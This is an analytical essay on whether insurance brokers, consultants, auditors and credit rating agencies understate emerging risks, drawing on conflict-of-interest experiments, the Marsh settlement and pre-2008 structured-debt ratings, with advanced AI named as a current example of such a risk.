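# Do professional advisers understate emerging risks? Structured finance, climate, cyber and advanced AI

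## What advisers do and when a risk counts as understated

Companies, pension funds and public bodies rarely investigate an unfamiliar risk themselves. They learn about it from insurance brokers, consultants, auditors and credit rating agencies, whose judgement affects how much cover a company buys, where a pension fund puts its money and what a board spends its time on. Critics have repeatedly accused these advisers of making new risks look smaller than the evidence warrants. The accusation is mostly about emerging risks, which have too little loss history to estimate their size from past claims or defaults. Subprime mortgage securities were one such risk before 2008. Cyberattacks and the effect of climate change on investments came later, and severe harm from advanced AI systems is a current example.

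### Who hires the adviser, who pays and who relies

An insurance broker finds cover for a client by studying what could go wrong in the client's business, identifying insurers able and willing to take on the risk, and negotiating terms with them. Brokers handle almost all business in London, a centre for large and unusual risks with about £60 billion of premiums in 2017. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, examined that market, and its *Wholesale Insurance Broker Market Study* (2019) describes how brokers earn fees from clients and commissions from insurers. A broker can receive both. In 2025, the American broker Brown & Brown earned $3.9 billion in base commissions, compared with $1.3 billion in fees (*NOTE 2 Revenues*). Insurers may also pay a contingent commission, which depends on factors such as the volume or profitability of the business the broker places, according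 to Marsh's *Annual Report 2025*.

Clients hire and rely on brokers, but insurers may supply most of a broker's income. The FCA found that brokers earn more by placing business in their own "facilities" (schemes in which insurers commit capacity in advance) than in the open market, and that some brokers had incomplete policies on conflicts of interest. It found no significant harm to competition and judged that most clients could get the information they needed. These findings are reassuring about price and choice, but the FCA was studying competition, not whether brokers assess the size of new risks correctly. Small firms also seem less alert than the large clients of the London market. Insurance Times reported, citing an FCA review of conflicts of interest, that fewer than 1% of small firms use their right to make a broker reveal what insurers pay it. Three quarters expected a commission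 of 15% or less, but the real figure was much higher.

Investment consultants advise pension trustees, who look after a workplace fund on behalf of its members. The consultants recommend a strategy, a mix of assets, and investment managers. Trustees hire them, but the advice also affects members, who may never meet them. *Serving UK pension schemes better* (2018), which followed an inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), estimates that consultants influence at least £1.6 trillion of pension assets. Trustees found it difficult to judge the quality of the advice they received. Some trustees also delegate investment decisions, which is known as fiduciary management. The CMA found that half of schemes gave this job to their existing consultant and only a third of trustees put it out to tender.

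Management consultants advise executives and governments on strategy and operations, and they charge mostly by time. Van Beek (2026), in *A Hybrid Management Consulting Business Model*, names two serious weaknesses. Consultants may recommend what suits the consultancy, and they rarely answer for the outcome, partly because clients struggle to measure what the advice achieved. Van Beek writes from experience as a practitioner who entered the field in 1983, and gives no data on how often either problem occurs.

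An auditor has a narrower job, which is to give an opinion on whether a company's financial statements present its position fairly under the accounting rules. Shareholders and lenders rely on that opinion. For companies listed in the United States, the eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, a federal rule, makes a committee of independent directors responsible for appointing the auditor, setting the fee and overseeing the work. This keeps the choice away from the executives whose accounts are under review, but the company still pays the fee. *AS 1000* (2024), a standard from the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, requires auditors to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the statements are free of material misstatement, which it defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. A clean opinion is a judgement about the accounts, and sometimes about the internal controls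 behind them, but it does not cover every risk that could make the company fail.

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower or a security is to pay what it owes. Investors use the grades, and regulation forbids some of them to hold low-rated securities. The security's issuer chooses and pays the agency, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Pagano and Volpin (2010), in *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options*, say that investors paid before the 1970s. They see the same conflict of interest in auditing, but argue that regulators treated rating agencies far more leniently than auditors. An issuer can also ask several agencies and use the most favourable answer, which is known as opinion shopping.

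Large firms combine several of these jobs. Marsh, with revenue of $27 billion in 2025, owns an insurance broker, a reinsurance broker, the investment consultant Mercer and the management consultancy Oliver Wyman. An adviser's incentives therefore depend more on its role than on the firm it belongs to, because different roles are paid in different ways. An issuer wants a high grade and a company wants a clean audit opinion, so the payer gains when the adviser finds little to worry about. A broker whose commission rises with the premium earns more when a nervous client buys more cover, and a consultant who bills by the day earns more from a problem big enough to need a project. If pay alone determined advice, we would expect brokers and consultants to exaggerate many new risks. A broker might still play down a gap in a policy, since admitting it could lose the sale.

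### Why poor advice can go unnoticed

A gatekeeper is an outsider whose approval a transaction needs. A listed American company cannot file its annual accounts without an independent accountant's certificate, and investors whose rules require a rating cannot buy an unrated bond. In *Understanding Enron*, the law professor John Coffee calls auditors, securities analysts and attorneys "reputational intermediaries", meaning that they stake their reputations on the information they vouch for. *Sustainability Assurance* (2025) describes them as "renting" their reputations to the company. Investors who would doubt a company's own claims accept them when a gatekeeper with more to lose vouches for them.

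Most brokers and consultants are not gatekeepers in this sense, since a client can ignore their opinion and go ahead. A broker's low estimate therefore mainly hurts the client who chose the broker, while a rating agency's low estimate hurts investors who had no say in choosing the agency.

A related idea in economics is the credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, explain it with a leaking car cooler. A mechanic who replaces only the gasket when the cooler is failing has underprovided. One who replaces the cooler when a new gasket would have been enough has overprovided, and one who replaces the gasket but bills for a cooler has overcharged. The owner often cannot tell which has happened. Advice on a rare disaster is even harder to check than an inadequate repair, which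 shows within days when the car leaks again.

The theory does not predict that experts tend to provide too little service. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer build on an earlier model in which the market keeps experts honest if customers are alike, each customer commits to the expert's recommendation, and there is either liability or verifiability. Liability means that the seller cannot get away with supplying too little. Verifiability means that the buyer can see which service the seller provided. Competition then equalises the profit on each service, so the seller gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. Risk advice fits these conditions badly. A client can confirm that a report arrived, but not how hard the adviser looked, and an adviser who faces a claim after a disaster can plead bad luck. Clients who shop for opinions also violate the commitment condition.

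The usual reply to such worries is that advisers have reputations to protect. Enriques, Romano and Tuch (2024) argue in *Green Gatekeepers* that reputation restrains the traditional gatekeepers of financial markets quite strongly, but restrains the certifiers of environmental claims much less. People who buy a product with a false green label lose little, enjoy feeling that they have behaved well, and often cannot follow the science behind the label. Only the difficulty of the science applies fully to risk advice, because a company that accepts a bad estimate of its own exposure eventually bears the loss, though this can take a long time when losses are rare.

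### Judging advice by the evidence of its time

An adviser understates a risk by presenting it as smaller or more certain than the evidence available at the time supported. That evidence includes published research, the adviser's own files and whatever the client would have supplied on request, but not later events.

Suppose the evidence supports a 1-in-100 chance of disaster each year. If a consultant reports 1 in 100 and a disaster happens the following spring, the consultant still did not understate the risk. Reporting 1 in 1,000 would understate it by a factor of ten, even if ten years then passed without a disaster. Those ten years would barely help distinguish the two estimates, because the chance of no disaster in that time is about 90% (0.99^10) at the higher risk and 99% at the lower one.

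Heavy losses do not by themselves show that advisers understated a risk. Pagano and Volpin point out that mortgage securities with the top AAA rating lost 70% of their value between January 2007 and December 2008, judging by the price of insurance against their default, and that the rating agencies then downgraded securities on a massive scale. They take this to suggest that the original ratings greatly understated the risk. They may well be right, but mortgages depend on a common housing market, so thousands of failures at once are closer to one unlucky event than to thousands of separate ones. Evidence of what the agencies' own data and staff showed before prices fell would make a stronger case.

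Auditing already has a test of this kind, the PCAOB's standard of due professional care. It concerns what the auditor does and how well, including whether the auditor weighed evidence that contradicts management's account. An auditor can meet it and still miss a fraud. But an adviser can understate a risk without being careless or acting in bad faith. An adviser who sincerely overlooked a well-known study has still understated the risk. One who faithfully reported evidence that turned out to be wrong has made an honest error. When evidence is thin, a faithful report gives a wide range, so a confident low figure understates the risk even if nobody had a better number.

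Understatement need not involve a number at all. It can take four forms, which some imaginary cases illustrate:

- A low figure: a consultant tells a pension fund that a hazard will cost it 2% of its assets, when published estimates run from 2% to 20%.
- An omission: a consultant's list of dangers to a factory leaves out flooding, although the client's records show two floods.
- A delay: a rating agency leaves a bond at the top grade for eight months after its analysts have noted a jump in missed payments.
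- An unclear contract: a broker arranges a property policy that neither includes nor excludes a fire started by a hacker. The client counts on being covered and the insurer has set nothing aside, so each believes that it carries less risk than it may. Insurers call this silent cover, as opposed to affirmative cover, which a policy grants in express words.

Many losses that follow advice fall outside the definition. A board may fail to act on a sound warning. An insurer may price a policy too low, or a bank may buy bad securities based on its own analysis, but each is misjudging a risk it takes with its own money. Advice can be hard to separate from other roles within one firm. Mercer advises pension funds on investments and also manages about $692 billion of assets, so a poor choice of investments could be an adviser's mistake, a manager's, or both.

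### When errors count as systematic

Errors are systematic when they go in the same direction across advisers and cases. A single scandal, however large, cannot show this. Coffee calls the collapse of the energy company Enron "maddeningly idiosyncratic" and denies that it proves a systematic governance failure, even though he thinks it is a model example of how gatekeepers fail.

Counting low estimates does not work either when records are short, because most estimates can be too low even when their average is correct. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 1% a year, and each adviser relies only on ten years of records from a different place. About 90% of the advisers find no disaster and put the risk at zero. The others find at least one and put it at 10% or more. The estimates average 1%, yet nine in ten are too low. The advisers who report zero understate the risk because they treat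 ten years without a disaster as proof of safety. They do so out of ignorance of statistics, not because of how they earn their living.

The historical record is also lopsided. A risk that advisers missed leads to lawsuits, official inquiries and academic papers, while one they exaggerated may only leave a client with more insurance than it needed. Anyone who collects famous failures will therefore find advisers understating risks, whether or not they generally do. A fair test has to include an equally thorough search for exaggeration. It also has to avoid counting the same mistake repeatedly, since ten reports that draw on one faulty model are closer to one observation than to ten.

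### The claim as four premises

The claim that advisers understate emerging risks, and are likely to do so with AI, depends on four premises. Each could fail separately.

1. Errors lean low. Advisers' departures from the evidence of the time must fall more often, or further, on the side of too little risk. An equally good collection of exaggerated risks would count heavily against this.

2. Pay, selection or shared ignorance causes the lean. Pay may tempt an adviser to shade an opinion. Selection works even on honest advisers, if clients keep the ones who worry them least. Shared ignorance needs no conflict of interest, only a profession that learns from the same thin data. It matters which of these is at work, because changing who pays the adviser would do nothing for a faulty model that everyone uses.

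3. Clients rely on the advice. Coffee's view, which Maier, in *Bookshelf*, quotes from his book on gatekeepers, is that no board can outperform its professional advisers. The British regulators' findings suggest that this varies: large insurance buyers could put some pressure on their brokers, while many pension trustees could not tell good advice from bad. Reliance can also occur without belief. Pagano and Volpin note that investors might buy a security with an inflated rating because regulation demands a high grade, or because their own incentives reward taking the risk. Such investors need the rating agency's stamp and may not care about its judgement.

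4. The same conditions hold for advanced AI. The risk in question is severe harm from the most capable systems, through misuse, loss of human control, or one fault that affects many users together. A short loss history would make it resemble the earlier emerging risks, but the resemblance has to extend to the advisers: who pays them, what they know, and whether boards act on what they hear.

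## How payment and selection change advice

A client can get comforting advice even when every adviser is honest, by asking several and using the answer it likes best. An adviser may also shade an opinion to keep a client, sometimes without noticing. The effect of the client's choice can be calculated with arithmetic alone. To find out whether advisers shade their opinions, researchers have run experiments with auditors, insurance agents and paid volunteers.

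### The lowest of several honest estimates

Suppose advisers independently and honestly estimate the same risk, and their estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the true value, with standard deviation s. A single estimate is right on average, but a client who gets two and uses the lower one will underestimate the risk by 0.56s on average.

The gap between the two estimates averages 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. The lower estimate is half that gap below the midpoint, and the midpoint is right on average, so the average shortfall is s/√π, or about 0.56s. The shortfall grows with each adviser the client adds, but by less each time. In the table, the true expected loss is £10 million a year and s is £3 million.

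| Advisers asked | Average shortfall of the lowest estimate | Chance that it falls below the truth | Average lowest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | £10.0m |
| 2 | 0.56s | 75% | £8.3m |
| 3 | 0.85s | 88% | £7.5m |
| 5 | 1.16s | 97% | £6.5m |

A client who asks five advisers and picks the lowest figure ends up with one about a third too low, yet an inspector who read all five firms' files might find nothing wrong in any of them. If the client shows lenders that figure without mentioning the other four, the lenders cannot correct for the choice. They could add the shortfall back if they knew how many advisers the client had asked and how widely the answers varied.

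Clients who shop around for a low risk estimate gain more when advisers disagree more. Advisers rarely differ much on car accidents, which have long records, but they can differ enormously on a risk with almost no loss history. Errors about rare events also tend to multiply rather than add. If one standard deviation is a factor of three, the lowest of five estimates is typically about 3.6 times too low (3^1.16).

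The calculation assumes that advisers' errors are independent, but advisers who use the same model or data share some of their errors, and a client cannot avoid a shared error by switching between them. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the shortfall is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. Shared errors may still make the whole profession's advice very misleading, but they do not result from clients shopping around.

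Many clients do not seem to shop around much. British pension trustees often hand investment decisions to the consultant they already have. In the London insurance market, the FCA found that, depending on the class of risk, 58% to 79% of clients buying more than ten policies in that class used a single broker. These clients may still have compared several brokers before choosing one, and they may drop a broker who worries them. Issuers of structured debt before 2008 had a more direct reason to shop around, since they needed a high rating to sell their securities.

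A client may also want a high number. A security manager asking the board for a bigger budget has a reason to pick the most alarming of three reports, which will be 0.85s too high on average. Opinion shopping therefore understates risks only when the person choosing the adviser wants them to look small. A company seeking a clean audit or a good credit rating usually does, but this is much less clear for a company deciding how much insurance to buy.

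### Fee pressure and the reputation argument

An adviser who fears losing a client may knowingly soften a report. Motivated reasoning can have the same effect less deliberately. People who want a conclusion to be true look harder for evidence for it and examine that evidence less critically, and they usually believe the result. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this "moral seduction" and argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If this is right, heavier penalties for dishonesty will have a limited effect, because these professionals do not think they are being dishonest.

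The main counterargument is that a firm with many clients has far more to lose from a scandal than it can gain by pleasing one of them. Suppose a client pays an adviser £200,000 a year and will leave if the adviser reports a high risk, while a scandal would cost the adviser £20 million. Softening the report is profitable only if it adds less than a 1% chance of a scandal each year. An adviser whose mistakes come to light every few months should expect to lose money by doing this.

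The argument is weaker for rare disasters. If the disaster has a 1% chance each year, and investigators would trace only half of such disasters back to the advice, the expected cost of softening the report is £100,000 a year, or half the fee. The partner who signed the report may also have retired by the time it happens.

It also matters whose opinion makes up an auditor's reputation. Investors want strict auditors, but a company that expects trouble may look for a lenient one, so a reputation for leniency can attract such companies. An experiment on pollution auditors in India gives the best evidence of how this works.

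### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, although an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

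Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half of the plants under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
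- They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund.
- They had engineering colleges measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were closer to the colleges' readings.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had the colleges check plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported airborne particle levels in a narrow band just below the legal limit at 73% of these plants, but the colleges found levels in that band at only 19%. The colleges found 59% of plants above the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement reduced this false reporting by about 80%.

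Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported fewer readings within the limit at plants that had not chosen or paid it, so better auditors did not cause the change. Average pollution at these plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cut their emissions.

The auditors' wish to please clients explains only part of the misreporting. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, and auditors who only wanted to please would have had little reason to make clean plants look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just inside the limit was cheaper than taking a proper measurement. Plants under the old system paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost around $800. Many auditors had probably not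 taken all the readings. Low fees can therefore distort advice even when the client does not care what it says.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. One clue about the accuracy bonus is that reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, after falling through the first year. But the bonus was not randomly assigned on its own, so something else that happened at that time could have caused the rise. This evidence is therefore weaker than the main result.

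### Auditors' judgement in the laboratory

False pollution readings are mostly a matter of honesty, but estimating an unfamiliar risk takes judgement, which leaves more room for motivated reasoning. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half the auditors that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

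The difference is modest, and the auditors' own valuations differed too little between the groups to rule out chance. But the conditions should have made the auditors wary of bias. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the title of the consent form they signed included "Auditor independence and bias". The cases were also hypothetical, so no auditor risked losing a client.

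A second experiment tested whether people could set their role aside when it paid to do so. The researchers recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, to play buyers and sellers of an imaginary company and the agents advising them. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value. They earned a bonus if their estimate came within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million. The two averages were almost $8 million apart, but when asked how far their role had moved their estimates, the two groups reported shifts that added up to about $1 million.

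How the agents were paid made no clear difference to these private estimates. The bias appeared among agents who received a fixed fee, those who received a share of the client's gain, and those who could hope for future work from the client. This suggests that working for one side is enough to distort a person's judgement. However, each combination of role and payment included only about nine agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay, and the sums involved were a few dollars. Pay did affect the advice that clients saw. Agents who hoped for future work suggested changes to the client's valuation 83% of the time, compared with about half for the others, and two thirds of those changes favoured the client even more.

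These results are compatible with those from Gujarat, where the reforms changed both whom the auditor worked for and how the auditor was paid. An adviser who receives a fixed fee but still depends on the client for the job may remain biased. In the laboratory, the bias favoured the client, so buyers' agents went too low and sellers' agents too high.

### When advisers disclose a conflict

A common remedy is to let advisers keep the payments that create a conflict of interest but require them to tell the client. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that this disclosure can backfire. People who know an adviser is biased generally do not discount the advice enough. The adviser may also exaggerate more, partly because having warned the client makes it feel fair and partly to offset the discount they expect the client to apply.

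Disclosing a conflict of interest can leave a client worse off. Suppose a house is worth £100,000, and an agent who gains from a high price values it at £110,000. Once the agent has to disclose this interest, the valuation rises to £130,000. The client subtracts £10,000 to allow for the bias and is left with £120,000, which is further from the true value than the first valuation was. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, observed this pattern when people estimated house prices. Advisers whose conflict was disclosed gave much more inflated figures, and the people they advised did not discount them enough.

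Other experiments are more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that the results conflict and that feedback, sanctions and social norms may reduce the harm. They argue that disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. The objection is reasonable because real clients seldom know this, but Cain co-wrote the original study and so is not a neutral judge.

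Competition between advisers may matter more. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy had agents advise clients on the value of jars of coins. The agents had a reason to talk up one jar, but they also had reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy conclude that mandatory disclosure can make advice worse, and may be unnecessary when agents compete for clients. This supports the reputation argument when the client who suffers from bad advice also decides whether to rehire the adviser. However, the value of a jar of coins is easy to check. A review of financial advice by RAND, an American research organisation, concludes that disclosure is unlikely to work alone but may be useful alongside other measures.

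*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017) reports field experiments on the advice that life insurance agents in India gave to customers. The agents overwhelmingly recommended unsuitable products that paid them high commissions, even though a better alternative was available at no extra cost. They also went along with what uninformed customers already believed, even when it was wrong. An earlier draft (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) found that when a new rule forced agents to disclose their commission on one product, they avoided disclosure by recommending other products that paid well and were not covered by the rule.

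These agents were trying to sell insurance, so they had little reason to reassure a worried customer. But an agent who agrees with whatever customers believe will also agree with a customer who thinks a danger is negligible. Commission can therefore lead agents to exaggerate or understate a risk, depending on what the customer already believes.

### Brokers' commissions and the Marsh case

The best-known case about brokers' pay concerns contingent commissions, which depend on volume or profit. In October 2004 Eliot Spitzer, New York's Attorney General, sued Marsh, the largest American broker. ThinkAdvisor's *Marsh To Pay $850 Million In Compensation (Updated)* (2005) reports that the complaint alleged Marsh had steered clients to insurers with which it had hidden pay agreements, and had asked insurers for rigged bids. A rigged bid is a quote that is not expected to win and makes the broker's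 preferred insurer look competitive.

Marsh and the New York Attorney General settled within four months (*Agreement Between the Attorney General of the State of New York*, 2005). Marsh set up an $850 million fund for American clients whose policies started between 2001 and 2004 and earned it contingent commissions (Business Insurance, *MMC settles Spitzer charges for $850 million*, 2005). Spitzer said the fund equalled about a year of Marsh's income from these commissions (Insurance Journal, 2005). Marsh apologised to its clients but neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

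Marsh and other large brokers stopped taking contingent commissions after the lawsuit, though industry groups still denied that the payments created a conflict of interest, according to Canadian Underwriter's *MMC settles with Spitzer for US$850 million* (2005). The payments have since returned, and Marsh's annual report for 2025 describes them.

If the allegations were true, clients paid too much or bought from the wrong insurer. Nobody accused Marsh of telling clients that their risks were small, and a commission based on volume gives brokers a reason to emphasize risks. A commission based on the insurer's profit is more troubling because it pays the broker more when policies produce fewer claims. The broker may then have less reason to insist on wide cover or to fight over unclear wording. This incentive is plausible, but the Marsh case does not show that any broker acted on it.

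Fourteen years later, the FCA looked for something similar in London and did not find it. It examined whether insurers had to "pay to play" by buying consultancy services from brokers or joining their facilities to win business. Of the 49 insurers it asked, 37 said they had such agreements, and most of these said that without them they would lose the services but would not otherwise be at a competitive disadvantage. The FCA also tested whether insurers that paid a broker more for services received a larger share of that broker's business between 2012 and 2016, and found no robust link. It then read more than 500 agreements and found no clear evidence of "pay to play".

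The FCA acknowledged that its statistics could not settle the matter, because so many insurers had signed agreements that there was too little variation, and that insurers may not want to upset brokers they depend on. The extra pay from facilities, 4–6% on comparable policies, also gave brokers an incentive to steer clients. Still, the London result is a good reason not to treat the conduct alleged in New York as typical. The two cases concern different markets and periods, and neither involved a test of brokers' advice about the size of a risk.

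Research on other financial firms has reached similar conclusions. In a 2007 review, the economists Hamid Mehran and René Stulz found that large-sample studies of conflicts of interest reach weaker and often more benign conclusions than journalists and politicians do. Reporters and prosecutors look for the worst cases, while a large sample also includes the many firms that behave well. But large samples are much easier to assemble for share recommendations, which investors can check within months, than for opinions about rare disasters. The review also predates the worst of the financial crisis. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang later used the ratings of collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by pools of debt) to argue that conflicts may matter much more than economists had thought.

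### From factories and households to large companies

The Gujarat experiment is most relevant to auditing and credit rating, where the client also pays to be examined, but the 29% figure should not be carried over even there. The plants were small or medium-sized, the price of an audit was often too low to cover the work, and the regulator barely read the reports. A global accounting firm faces inspections and lawsuits and charges enough to do the work properly. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply in other sectors. The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over than its size, since professional auditors in the American experiment also favoured the company that had supposedly hired them.

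These findings are harder to extend to brokers and consultants, whose clients usually bear the cost of bad advice themselves. The households in the Indian insurance study knew little about what they were buying, whereas large companies often employ skilled insurance buyers who can put some pressure on brokers. However, much of that skill comes from renewing the same kinds of policy every year and seeing which claims insurers pay. A company facing a new risk has no such experience, so in this respect it may be closer to those households than its size suggests, though none of these experiments tested this.

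The advice is also much harder to check. In Gujarat, an engineering college could usually measure the same chimney again within two weeks, and the researchers could pay auditors according to the result. Nobody can do this with an estimate of a disaster that may not happen for fifty years.

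## Credit ratings and sales advice on structured debt before 2008

Credit ratings of structured debt are easier to check afterwards than most advice about rare disasters. Before 2008 the rating agencies graded tens of thousands of similar securities and recorded their assumptions, and within a few years the results were known and very bad. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA, the top grade. Heavy losses alone do not prove that the agencies understated the risk. The assumptions behind the ratings are better evidence, and several studies have examined them.

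### Why correlation decides the rating

A bank that creates structured debt pools many loans and sells claims on the income in layers, or tranches. Losses fall first on the lowest tranche, then on each one above it in turn, and reach the senior tranche last. Weak loans can therefore back a bond that looks very safe. An investor whose rules forbid buying B-rated company loans can buy a AAA bond backed by a pool of them. Benmelech and Dlugosz put the AAA share of a typical deal at 70% to 85%.

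The senior tranche is safe only if the loans do not default together. Suppose a pool holds 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the senior tranche loses money if more than 15 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 27,000.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a slump, in which each loan defaults with probability 25%. Outside a slump the probability is 2.8%, so the average is still 5%. In a slump, more than 15 loans will almost certainly default, so the senior tranche's overall chance of a loss is about 1 in 10. That is about 2,700 times higher than before, although the pool's expected loss is the same. Correlation has moved risk to the senior tranche from the lowest one, which is now more likely to face only a few defaults.

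A small correlation is enough to do this. In the slump example, the correlation between any two loans is about 0.09, on a scale where 0 means that defaults are unrelated and 1 means that they always happen together. It is also easy to miss, because if each year has an independent 10% chance of a slump, an analyst with ten years of records has a 35% chance of never having seen one.

CDOs built from the tranches of other deals are even more sensitive. Suppose each pool also has a middle tranche that fails if more than 10 of the pool's loans default. A bank then combines the middle tranches from 100 pools into a CDO, and the CDO's senior tranche fails if more than 15 of those middle tranches fail.

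| Tranche | Chance of failure if defaults are independent | Chance of failure if all pools share a 10% risk of a slump |
|---|---|---|
| Senior tranche of one pool | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Middle tranche of one pool | 1 in 87 | 1 in 10 |
| Senior tranche of the CDO | less than 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 |

Pooling the middle tranches makes the CDO's senior tranche almost perfectly safe if losses in the underlying pools are independent, but it adds no protection if one slump hits every pool.

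The agencies did allow for correlation, and *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2012) describes how. Moody's treated a pool as a smaller number of independent assets and called that number the diversity score. The 100 loans in the slump example behave roughly like 10 independent assets, which would put the senior tranche's chance of a loss at 9%. A score of 20 would put it at 1.6%, and a score of 40 at 0.3%. S&P simulated the pool's losses many times with an assumed correlation, then checked whether the tranche could survive all but the rarest results. Both methods depended on a number that nobody could observe directly and that strongly affected the rating.

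### Ratings above the agency's own model

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained the information that one of the three big agencies had used to rate 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's model allowed to be AAA with the share that the agency rated AAA. The correlation between the two shares was only 0.49, whereas they would have been nearly identical if the model had decided the ratings. Of the agency's adjustments, 84% were upward, and on average they added AAA debt equal to 12.1% of the CDO.

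The agency raised the AAA share most in CDOs where its model gave the lowest share. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model gave 42.6% and the agency added another 26.8%. In the top fifth, the AAA share was 85.3%, with almost no adjustment. This looks like an agency working backwards from the tranche size that issuers wanted. But analysts who distrusted extreme results from a crude model might have produced the same pattern, so Griffin and Tang looked for legitimate reasons for the adjustments. Neither the experience of the CDO's manager nor protections such as insurance explained them. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, which is hard to explain if analysts were correcting the model's mistakes.

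The agency also failed to apply its own limit on default risk. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDOs that closed before April 2007 met its stated AAA standard, and most of the rest met only its AA standard. New CDOs began to comply around the start of that April. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average, eight steps lower, without the adjustments and the looser standard.

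This is strong evidence of understatement, because the lower grade came from the agency's own model at the time. A modelling error common to the profession cannot explain why an agency departed from its model. However, the data come from one agency and do not record why its analysts made each adjustment. The model may have assumed too little correlation, in which case the adjustments made an existing error worse.

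Griffin and Tang's comparison of two departments inside one agency comes closer to isolating the effect of fees. The ratings department earned fees by rating new CDOs, and the surveillance department monitored them afterwards. Griffin and Tang found that the ratings department made more favourable assumptions. Neither changes in the pool, nor long gaps between the two departments' reports, nor the market's collapse in 2007 explained the difference. CDOs with more favourable initial assumptions were also more likely to be downgraded.

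The two departments had access to the same research, so ignorance alone is a poor explanation for the gap between them. But the gap does not account for the whole disaster. If the ratings department had followed the other department's procedures, only about a fifth of the CDOs would have had a AAA tranche that failed a key test.

### Shopping and catering

Issuers could shop for ratings cheaply. They had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely result before asking for a rating, and they could pay a small fee to drop an agency whose rating they disliked. Choosing the most favorable ratings in this way would inflate published ratings even if every agency kept to its standards. Ratings can also be inflated through catering, in which an agency loosens its standards to win business. Publishing every rating an issuer had asked for would help investors correct for shopping,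 but it would not reveal that all the agencies had become too generous.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in a later version of *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested whether issuers shopped for ratings or agencies catered to issuers. If agencies were honest and issuers only shopped, CDOs with two AAA ratings should have done better than those with one, because an issuer showing a single AAA may have failed to get a second. But in a sample of 2,790 CDOs, AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. Investors had paid more for the tranches with two ratings by accepting lower yields.

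The researchers had both agencies' assumptions for 716 of the CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' assumed default probabilities differed by 30% on average and their assumed correlations by 57%. In a common model, these differences changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5%. Yet the final ratings hardly differed. Among tranches in the wider sample that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96.3% of them by value received AAA from both.

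The agencies' adjustments to their model results narrowed the gap between them. When Moody's model allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P allowed 7% more than its own model did. When S&P's assumptions were more generous by the same amount, Moody's raised its AAA amount by 3.5%. S&P might have had other information that supported Moody's view, but later events count against this. The adjustments predicted downgrades, and the agency that had originally seen more risk in a CDO later cut its rating further, so its initial doubts had been sound.

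Eric Kolchinsky, who was in charge of rating these CDOs at Moody's, described the pressure to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry. He said he had managed to refuse only one especially questionable deal, and that the banker then brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted. His account also shows why shopping and catering are hard to separate completely, since an agency has a reason to match a lenient rival only because the issuer can leave. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge this, but their results rule out a market in which issuers shopped and agencies kept to their standards.

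### Favours to large clients

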